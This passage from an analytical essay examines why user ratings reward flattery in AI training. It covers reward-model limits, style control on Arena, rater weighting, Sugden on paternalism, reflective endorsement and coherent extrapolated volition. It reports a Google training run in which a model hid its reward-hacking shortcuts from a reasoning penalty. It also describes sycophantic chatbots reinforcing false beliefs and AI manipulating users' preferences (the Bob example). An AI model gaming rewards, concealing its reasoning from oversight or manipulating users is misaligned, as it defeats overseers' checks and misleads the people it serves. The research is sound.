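gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread in quality between possible answers, and p is the share of them that are relevant to any one question. Because M, the number of comparisons, appears inside a logarithm, extra data helps little. Ignoring p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Training should also go no further than the data supports, which means K should grow roughly in line with the logarithm of M. When Aouad and colleagues ran an experiment like Gao and colleagues' with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

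Developers can't use these results to find when reliability peaks, because all three studies use another AI model's preference as the "true" quality. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they want. If people reward confident errors, a gold model that imitates them will too. Stopping training at the top of the curve would then give the model people approve of most, which may not be the most reliable. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, human approval was higher after training than before, so a developer who watched only approval would have seen no reason to stop.

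### Reversing the sign

If users trust the less reliable answers, it may seem that a developer could simply train a model to get low ratings. An invented example shows why this fails. Suppose that an answer's rating r depends on its reliability q and its flattery s:

r = q + 2s

Across a pool of answers, q and s each have a variance of 1. The more flattering answers tend to be less reliable, with a correlation of −0.7. Then

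cov(r, q) = 1 + 2 × (−0.7) = −0.4

var(r) = 1 + 4 + 4 × (−0.7) = 2.2

corr(r, q) = −0.4 / √2.2 ≈ −0.27

This inversion occurs even though the raters value reliability. Given two equally flattering answers, they always prefer the more reliable one. But they care more about flattery, and the more flattering answers in this pool are usually less reliable.

Picking low-rated answers from the pool helps slightly. An answer rated one standard deviation below average is expected to be 0.27 standard deviations more reliable than average and 0.88 standard deviations less flattering.

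Training is different because it can produce answers that were never in the pool. The correlation of −0.7 describes the model's old answers and need not hold for new ones. The lowest possible rating goes to an answer that is both unflattering and unreliable, so a model trained to lower its ratings will reduce both flattery and reliability if it can change them separately. If they are equally easy to change, the quickest way to lower the rating removes one unit of reliability for every two units of flattery. Very light training might still help, since it mostly changes how often the model gives its existing answers, but the benefit would disappear with heavier training.

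For instance, if a user is sure that the two cake pans hold the same amount, the lowest-rated answer might scold the user and claim that the round pan holds more.

Reversing the sign would also do harm where ratings already favor the more reliable answer. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favored the correction on 60% to 70% of questions. Training for low scores on those questions would teach a model to endorse users' mistakes.

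A better approach is to measure the flattery and subtract its effect. In the example, q = r − 2s, so once s is known, the rating gives reliability exactly. Even a partial correction improves matters:

| Share of flattery's effect removed | Correlation of the corrected rating with reliability |
|---|---|
| None | −0.27 |
| 25% | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.39 |
| 75% | 0.88 |
| All | 1.00 |

The correlation turns positive once the developer has removed about 29% of the effect. But a positive correlation in the pool is not enough to make training safe. With half the effect removed, the corrected rating is q + s, which still rewards flattery as much as reliability. Hard training would still raise this rating through flattery if flattery were easier to produce than reliability.

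### Removing the distortion

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction of this kind for real reward models. When a user's question contains a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with it. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common than it was before:

λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. If the reward does not favor agreement, the penalty is zero. In the cake pan example, seven people in ten preferred the wrong answer. If the user already believed that answer, the penalty would be 0.85, which cancels its lead. The penalty only stops training from making the problem worse, so a model that often agreed with users' mistakes before training would continue to do so.

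Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when picking the best of several answers. Measuring agreement is harder than subtracting it, because a developer has to know which of the users' beliefs are false and needs a detector that recognizes agreement even when the model only implies it, for instance by choosing which facts to mention. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its errors. Wen and colleagues tried to detect false answers from a model's internal activity, but a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on their own model.

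A penalty can also remove the signs of a problem while the problem grows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

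Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives more detail. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run. If those signs are a fair measure, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

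A penalty on flattery could fail in the same way if the detector recognized only open praise. The model might then learn to agree with users in a neutral tone, the kind of flattery that raised trust in Sun and Wang's experiment. The detector would register less flattery, and the developer would discover the failure only by checking independently whether the answers were right.

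## The case for keeping user ratings and asking better questions

Independently checking whether answers are right is slow and expensive, and users want more from an answer than correctness. One option is to keep user ratings but collect them more carefully. On this view, users are the proper judges of an assistant, and ratings are unreliable because developers ask users a vague question at a time when they can't know the answer.

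### Why users should be the judges

Users know things about their own situation that nobody else does. Suppose two answers about the cake pans are both correct, but one lists the volume of every common pan and the other just says to use a little over half the batter. Which is better depends on whether the user is writing a cookbook or has a cake half mixed.

Ratings are also plentiful. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models and called human satisfaction the "ultimate end-to-end metric". Ratings also keep developers answerable, because a company that trains on them has to respond to complaints, even those its experts think unfounded. If it trained toward its own idea of a good answer instead, it could dismiss every unhappy user as mistaken.

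Overriding users' judgment for their own good is also paternalism. The economist Robert Sugden rejects the usual excuse for it, that people choose inconsistently and fall for things like a confident tone. Economists have traditionally defended free choice by assuming that people have consistent preferences and that markets satisfy them. Behavioral economics undermined the assumption of consistent preferences by showing that choices often depend on how someone presents the options. In *The Opportunity Criterion*, Sugden (2004) set out to defend free choice without that assumption. His criterion, as stated in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, is that whenever people face a choice, they should have the opportunity to satisfy whatever preferences they then want to act on. They do not first have to show that those preferences are rational.

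*Paternalism and Entrepreneurship* (Sugden, 2018) describes a man who plans on Friday to spend Saturday tidying his garden shed. On Saturday he sees the sunshine and goes to the beach instead. A café owner there has bought extra crab because she expected people to come on impulse. She serves the preference he has that day rather than the one he had planned to have, and Sugden thinks we all have reason to value this.

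The argument is addressed to citizens, about their own interests, rather than to an official deciding what is good for them. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares it to choosing a pension at 30. You can want more options without knowing your future tastes, just as you can prefer a larger pension without knowing whether you will spend it on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs.

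Sugden concedes that some people want outside limits on their future choices, for instance to resist addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for them, but he considers such cases exceptional. They may be more common with AI, since a user who tells an assistant to be blunt even when bluntness stings is asking for such a limit. *Taking psychology seriously* objects that opportunity alone does not give people a sense of control, because they also need the capabilities to use it. Sugden answers a similar complaint by arguing that a sense of control is like health, something people can pursue through the options they have.

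This is a good argument for letting AI users choose between a warm assistant and a blunt one without justifying the choice, but a weaker argument for training on ratings. The man at the café gets the sandwich he orders, but a user rates an answer after receiving it, and the rating changes what the model later tells other people. Users who enjoy flattery can therefore cause the model to flatter users who don't.

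### Asking people instead of watching them

Social media shows how much the choice of measure matters. Sites usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent looking, and so treat behavior as evidence of what people want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with asking users directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and reported the emotions each one expressed and provoked, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

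The tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile toward political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left participants feeling worse about the other side. Participants liked them only slightly more overall (by 0.06) and liked the political ones less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted, especially in politics.

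Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated, keeping the ten that the participant most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed. But almost all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore show them more of what they already agree with.

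This part of the analysis was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets. The algorithm had picked about half of them, so civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without shifting the feed toward the participant's own side. But that fix adds a standard chosen by the researchers rather than the users.

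Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference showed people *less* content from their own racial or religious group. Perhaps some biases are reflexes that disappear when people stop to answer a question, while others are preferences they still hold after thinking. A liking for flattery could be either, and a better question would help only if it is a reflex.

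### Changing what raters judge and what they know

A thumbs-up combines accuracy, tone, length and effort in one rating. Asking a rater whether the two pans hold the same amount would at least draw attention to the geometry. Jones and colleagues' results give some support for asking more specific questions. Participants without feedback told the assistants apart more clearly when asked about past errors than when asked whether they would follow the advice.

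Closer questioning can also distort people's estimates. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a simulated system that located objects in images. Some participants only marked its output right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes it had drawn. Those who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. Every group thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

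The researchers then switched to a task with no single right answer, choosing the words that best identify a text's topic. Making corrections no longer affected trust, and participants thought the system was improving, which was also false. A drop in trust that affects all answers equally cancels out when raters compare answers to the same question, but a developer who pooled ratings from two different forms could mistake the effect of changing the form for a change in answer quality.

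Showing raters the correct answer first has better support, since feedback allowed participants in Jones and colleagues' study to act on an assistant's record. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a version that doesn't require revealing the answer. When a participant's trust was high, the assistant gave reasons its advice might be wrong, and when trust was low, reasons it might be right. This reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice) by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Only making people pause led them to accept wrong advice less often but did not stop them from rejecting correct advice.

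These are among the few recent results that compare a changed setting with known correct answers, though the researchers measured decisions rather than ratings. The method also depends on knowing how much each user trusts the assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer this reliably from the interactions, so a real assistant would have to keep asking users.

A developer who already has the correct answer can score the model's accuracy directly, without asking raters. Showing raters the answer still helps them judge everything else. If they know that both answers about the pans are correct, they can say which is clearer, and if they know that one is wrong, they won't give it credit for sounding confident.

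### How style control works

Developers can also leave the question alone and adjust the votes afterward. The best-known method is *style control*, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. LMSYS, the group behind the site at the time, suspected that long, heavily formatted answers were winning votes that they did not deserve. It added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

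log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and the γ terms measure how much each difference sways voters. For length, the calculation starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens (words or pieces of words) give a difference of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. LMSYS then put the four measures on a common scale and fitted all the β and γ values to the votes together. The leaderboard ranks models by β alone, which estimates how they would do against each other if their answers had the same length and formatting.

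Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That is a small edge in a single vote, but it was enough to reorder the leaderboard:

| Model | All questions: rank before and after | Hard questions: rank before and after |
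|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The new ranking matched LMSYS's impression that votes had underrated Claude, but LMSYS did not check that ranking against the models' accuracy. The adjustment could also overcorrect because, as LMSYS points out, an answer that reasons step by step may be both longer and better. The formula can then attribute some of that quality to length and rank a model that explains its work too low.

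The correction can also remove too little, because it accounts only for what someone thought to measure. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emojis and tone to the correction, using an AI model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model dropped in the ranking after this change, while the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

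Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two more biases in votes from a new format, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term to correct for each. Style affected votes on AI search tools differently than votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena returned the search leaderboard to the plain formula while it studied the difference. Scale AI's competing leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also corrects for how long answers take to load.

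None of the terms in style control measures confidence or agreement with the user. A model could write short, plain, unemotional answers that endorse whatever the user believes, and style control would not adjust its votes.

### Choosing raters and asking them twice

Some raters spot errors better than others, so a developer can test them and keep the good ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyzes a common test, in which an expert judges some of the same comparisons and the developer counts how often each rater agrees with the expert. If the developer has no other evidence, the best rule is to keep the raters whose count reaches a pass mark. With 20 test questions and a pass mark of 15, a rater who agrees with the expert 80% of the time passes about 80% of the time, while one who agrees 60% of the time passes about 13% of the time. But a rater may disagree with the expert because of taste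 rather than error, so the test is fairer when its questions have checkable answers.

A developer can also keep every rater and weight their votes. If raters make their mistakes independently and each is right with probability p, the ideal weight for a vote between a right and a wrong answer is log(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one of the better raters outweighs three of the others. A rater who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their vote counts against the answer they chose. But if raters all fall for a confident tone, their mistakes are not independent, and even a large, carefully weighted majority can be wrong.

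Agreement among raters is much easier to measure than accuracy, and several recent studies of rating quality rely on it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a rater was 3.65 percentage points more likely to agree with other raters when their preference was strong than when it was weak. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while switching between the answers was more common among those who disagreed. Arena has discarded careless votes since September 2025 by filtering out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The signs found in these studies could help a developer do the same, but they would not catch raters who carefully and consistently prefer the wrong answer.

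Asking the same person again has a similar weakness. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same answer in 68% of them. They stuck with their first choice 74% of the time when they had called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance. A single vote is evidently a noisy record even of what the voter likes. But if raters have learned nothing in the meantime, their second ratings can only show whether they are consistent. A second rating is better evidence of an answer's reliability if the rater has tried the answer in between, for example by baking a cake from the recipe it gave.

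### Whether correcting ratings is paternalistic

These repairs should help most where users can check an answer or will soon learn the truth. Someone who doubts an answer about cake pans can check it by filling both pans with water. Even without such a check, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the better chatbot, so ratings may need only a modest correction in some settings. The repairs look less promising for harder tasks. Wen and colleagues asked their judges specifically about correctness, but training the model still made the judges worse at telling whether its answers were correct.

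Correcting for confidence or flattery need not be the paternalism that Sugden opposes, because a person who asks whether two pans hold the same amount wants to know whether they do, and a flattering wrong answer does not tell them. Sugden separates false beliefs about facts from tastes that shift with context. He accepts an example from the economist Douglas Bernheim in which a woman called Norma chooses a yellow box of fruit over a red one because she misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas. It holds pears, and if she had looked inside both boxes she would have chosen the apples in the red one. Saying that the red box is better for her overrides none of her tastes. Sugden (2025), in *The market as a public space*, also treats it as universally accepted that sellers' offers should not be deceptive. A confident wrong answer can mislead a user as badly as a deceptive offer, even if nobody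 intended it to.

Sugden does require that the people liable to make an error acknowledge it. Most consumers would admit that they don't read all the small print in insurance contracts, so they could reasonably approve of a regulator that makes the important clauses stand out. Sugden questions whether car buyers believe they neglect fuel costs. If they don't, he says, his approach cannot justify fuel-economy rules as a way of correcting their mistake.

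A developer could try to meet this condition by asking users in advance whether their ratings should still count if they turn out to have rewarded false claims. Most would probably say no. Users who knowingly prefer encouragement to accuracy could choose an assistant that provides it, without changing what everyone else gets.

This agreement in principle is least useful when the ratings are most misleading. Some of the Claude users Sharma and colleagues studied had come to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them. They might well agree that false answers should not win, but deny that the answers they got were false. Asking a more specific question, or asking again three days later, would probably get the same reply. To discount their ratings, a developer would have to rely on someone else's judgment of what is true.

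## The case for reflective endorsement

Users might accept a correction more readily if they still made the final judgment. This is the appeal of reflective endorsement as a target, under which an assistant should serve what its user would approve of when informed, calm and given time to think. A user who rates the wrong answer about the cake pans highly would presumably prefer the correct one after measuring the pans, and the assistant should go by that preference.

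Reflective endorsement is meant to discard users' mistakes while leaving them in charge. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. A friend can warn her without rejecting her idea of a good marriage, because this marriage would fail by her own standards. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives the intuition behind using her standards, which is that the goals by which we judge a person's life should not be completely alien to that person.

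Endorsement can be actual or hypothetical. Actual endorsement is what people say after reflecting. Developers can collect it, but people reflect with whatever information and patience they have. Hypothetical endorsement is what people would say under better conditions. Developers can only estimate it, as with the informed preferences on Gabriel's list.

### The fully informed adviser

Philosophers developed the hypothetical version as a theory of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. In its simplest form, something is good for you if you would want it with full information. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates a problem with this through the example of an uneducated laborer. With full information, he would know mathematics and might long to work on a difficult problem, but that has little bearing on what would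 improve the life he actually has.

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. In a passage that Shemmer quotes, Railton says that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual situation with full information and without errors of reasoning. For example, if the patient with air trapped under the skin had a doctor's knowledge, he might want to study his own scans. But as an adviser, he would probably want his actual self to get a plain explanation and ask about draining the air around the lung.

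Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. An adviser who compares possible lives has to know what each is like, and a description may not be enough. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, reconstructs the argument by imagining that the adviser lives through all the lives in turn. If the adviser remembers the earlier lives, they know too much to experience the later ones as an ordinary person would. If they forget each life before starting the next, they may reach a different verdict in each, with no neutral position from which to choose between them.

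Connie Rosati raised a similar objection in 1995. As Shemmer summarizes it, the adviser would have to hold conflicting points of view at once, which is impossible. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives a simple case. If you marry, you will develop such high standards for marriage that you wish you were single, but if you stay single, your standards will remain lower and you will wish you were married. Asking your future self therefore does not settle which life is better.

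Rosati also argued that full information might change people so much that they could deny the adviser was really them, and so have no reason to care what the adviser wanted. She was unsure how strong this argument was. She allowed that an adviser who is a very different person can still have authority by addressing the concerns that made someone seek a better-informed view.

Most replies to Sobel accept a less than perfect adviser. Gwern points out that the argument requires the adviser never to make a mistake, a standard no ethical system could meet. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, much as people do with ice cream flavors. Anton Tupa denies that an adviser has to take up the point of view of a life to judge it.

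These replies are good enough for most of what people ask an AI assistant. The baker's adviser needs to know two areas and the patient's needs to know what usually causes trapped air, but neither has to live anyone else's life. Sobel's objection matters more when someone asks whether to marry, emigrate or have children, because the choice may change the standards that person later judges it by. An assistant can describe what each option has been like for other people, but it has no basis for saying which one the user would endorse on reflection.

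Shemmer adds a problem that remains even if the adviser knows everything. Suppose your informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the facts allow but do not require, and now wants you to convert too. You would have no good reason to obey. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent does not help, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

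Shemmer's solution is that advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to the person receiving it. If that person cannot follow the reasons, someone they could reasonably trust must be able to. This is a useful test for AI developers. A company that overrides a user's rating because "you would agree if you knew better" should be able to give reasons that the user or their doctor could accept.

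### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied a similar idea to AI. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but not his *volition*, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky had in mind a future superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity. It would start from what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed together. "Coherent" means the AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky presented the proposal as unfinished and said he might abandon it within a year. He also intended it only as a first step, which could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favored something better.

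The most useful part for today's assistants is his account of how far to trust an extrapolation. He describes three things that can weaken one:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would readily agree that he wants box B, so the distance is short.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not.

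As these increase, Yudkowsky wants the AI to become cautious about acting on people's behalf but remain willing to stop things they would regret. If people's distant future selves would probably greatly value cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but a better reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes.

He sets a stricter limit for human helpers, who should not extrapolate beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are too bad at predicting each other's wishes and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. A company deciding what its users "really" want seems closer to the human helper than to the superintelligence, and it also has a commercial interest in the answer. It should probably extrapolate only slightly, so that it can explain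 the correction and find out whether the user accepts it.

### From interviews to a moral graph

A developer can also collect actual endorsement, most simply by asking for ratings a day later. A delay gives strong feelings time to fade, even if the user learns nothing new. A deliberated rating adds information, because the rater first reads or discusses reasons for and against each answer. But whoever supplies the reasons can influence the rating.

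Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a method called *moral graph elicitation*, which asks people to reflect on the values behind an answer rather than on the answer itself. They define a value as a consideration that guides a person's choice and matters for more than practical reasons. For example, when someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend, looking for a place that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value, while checking that it is open is only practical.

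They recruited 500 people representative of the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what a chatbot should consider when answering. If someone replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about their own past choices and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summarized the result on a *values card*, with a title, a short description and a list of things to look for. Participants could edit the card until it was right. About 97% ended up with a card.

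The cards are more specific than words like "honesty". One person who values honesty may look for doubts about the evidence behind a claim, while another may look for wording that people could misunderstand. A developer can check an answer for either of these more easily than for "honesty".

Participants then judged which values were wiser. A value counts as wiser than an earlier one if it clarifies what was important about the earlier value or balances it with further concerns, so that a person no longer needs the earlier value in that situation. GPT-4 wrote stories about people moving from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the character had become wiser. When a majority agreed that the character had, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took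 15 minutes to finish the whole process.

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values using PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to an arrow from a value that itself ranks highly. They tested whether this method ranks the values of people with relevant experience higher. In 60 interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and they most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, "Informed Autonomy" rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is one value on one question, but it suggests that a group can recognize experience without someone choosing the experts in advance.

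About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. After seeing their value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. The process scored higher on such questions than one in which people vote on written principles for an AI.

These figures measure whether people approve of the process, not whether it produces better advice. As with ordinary ratings, people can approve of a process that has misled them. GPT-4 wrote its stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story may sway people. Researchers could test this by writing equally good stories in which the characters change their values in the opposite direction. If participants approved of those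 too, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than people's values.

The moral graph also does not settle factual questions. A chatbot that follows the "Informed Autonomy" card should help the girl make her own informed decision, but the card contains no medical information, so it cannot be used to check whether what the chatbot tells her is true.

### When the AI changes the judge

All these methods assume that a person's reflective judgment exists independently of the AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the AI can change that judgment. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget all that and order fast food.

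Sugden defended the man who went to the beach instead of tidying his shed, so he would probably side with the later Alice, unless her craving was like an addiction. But suppose the assistant had learned in training that Alice was more satisfied when it soothed her worries about her health than when it encouraged her to eat well. The later Alice may be sincerely content with an outcome that would have horrified the earlier one.

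Carroll and colleagues analyze such cases by letting a person's reward function (the scores they would give to the AI's actions) change over time. In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates this content and scores it −100. After seeing it, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores it +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state.

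The table works through five rounds, with a score of 0 from the original Bob when the AI does nothing.

| Whose scores count | Show conspiracy theories every round | Never show them | What the AI learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 0 | Never show them |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 | Show them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 | 0 | Show them |

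Scoring each round by Bob's current opinion makes manipulation worthwhile from the third round on. Using his final opinion makes it worthwhile immediately, since his earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard RLHF resembles scoring by final opinion, because people judge an answer after reading it. In the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, for example, participants rated the flattering chatbot after it had made them surer that they were right.

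Counting only the original Bob's opinion can block changes for the better, even though it seems safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing him the theories and will draw him back in if he loses interest, which Carroll and colleagues call *lock-in*.

The original self doesn't always choose well for the later one either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he is.

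A developer cannot tell from Bob's scores alone which version of him to trust. If the conspiracy theories were instead piano lessons that he dreaded at first and then came to love, his scores could be the same, but most people would think the lessons were good for him. To tell teaching from manipulation, a developer has to know how the AI changed him, for instance whether it gave him accurate information and whether he could have stopped.

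Reflective endorsement means trusting the version of Bob who is calm and well informed. Carroll and colleagues place coherent extrapolated volition among the approaches in which designers choose one set of preferences as correct. They have no objection if the choice is good, but the mathematics cannot determine it, so someone must decide what counts as well informed and which influences are legitimate.

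Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious. One of their own proposals allows an AI to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as satisfied with the action as with inaction. This rule permits a change that every version welcomes, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction. It would also rule out the piano lessons if his original self objected to them throughout.

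These deliberately simple examples assume that the AI's designers know exactly how a person's preferences will change. Real designers know much less. The examples still show why waiting for users to reflect is not enough, because a conversation may already have changed the values and beliefs they reflect with.

### Reflecting on a false belief

The hardest case for reflective endorsement is a user who reflects and still endorses a false belief that came from the AI. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man that an intelligence agency is watching him. A week later, when he is calm, the developer asks whether the conversation helped him, and he says it did. Some of the Claude users who had acted on such beliefs also gave their conversations high ratings. A week of reflection may even strengthen the man's belief if he spends it noticing parked cars and taking them as evidence of surveillance.

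The man believes an agency is watching him, so his actual endorsement supports the chatbot that agrees with him. His hypothetical endorsement does not, because if he knew that nobody was watching, he would presumably not want a chatbot to tell him otherwise. Yudkowsky describes a Fred who refuses even to discuss whether the diamond might be in box B, but who would still be bewildered to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition muddled, which gives the AI less reason to act on it. But the man who believes he is being watched may never encounter anything that proves him wrong.

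Evidence that the man's belief is false should matter to him because he wants to be safe, and a false belief about who threatens him does not make him safer. Imagining a better-informed version of him shows why the evidence matters, but it is not evidence that the belief is false.

This is a reason to treat reflection on facts separately from reflection on values. David Enoch made a related point in 2005, in a passage that appears in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on the watch, and a watch with a weak battery may show the wrong time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and nobody would need to charge the battery.

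People are more likely to get the facts right when they are calm, informed and have time to think, but a direct check is better where one is possible. Thinking alone can correct some errors, such as a mistake in working out the area of a cake pan, but it cannot supply missing information. Few patients, for example, could work out for themselves that a collapsed lung was letting air under their skin.

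Enoch criticized theories in which a person's approval makes something good for them. He argued that if approval does this, it is unclear why it should count for more under better conditions. One answer is that people often want those conditions themselves. The woman in Sobel's example would probably want to know about the incompatibility before marrying, whether or not she accepted a theory that informed choices are better.

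The distinction suggests using outside evidence to settle whether an agency is watching the man, and asking him whether he would rather hear the truth gently or bluntly and whom he wants to talk to about it. Shemmer's test offers some protection against abuse, because it requires the developer's reasons for correcting him to make sense to someone he could reasonably trust, such as a sister or a doctor. Other people can judge whom he has good reason to trust. The test therefore still applies if he no longer trusts either of them, perhaps because of what the chatbot told him.

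Yudkowsky is more willing to stop things than to start them, which also helps here. A developer who cannot predict what the man would want after recovering can still be fairly sure he would not want the chatbot to invent more evidence. That justifies training the chatbot to stop inventing evidence, but not training it to steer him toward the life the developer thinks he should lead.

Many requests for advice mix facts and values too closely for a developer to separate them in advance. A woman who asks whether to forgive her partner for lying is asking about her values, but her question assumes that he lied. If he didn't, and the chatbot accepts the assumption, she may reflect for a week, reach a decision that fits her deepest values, and leave him over a lie he never told.

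## The case for expert judgment and agreed standards

Users cannot learn missing facts through reflection, but experts can often supply them because they have the training and time to see errors that users miss. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had ten minutes at most and were often misled by a trained model's wrong answers. A specialist can spend an hour and look things up.

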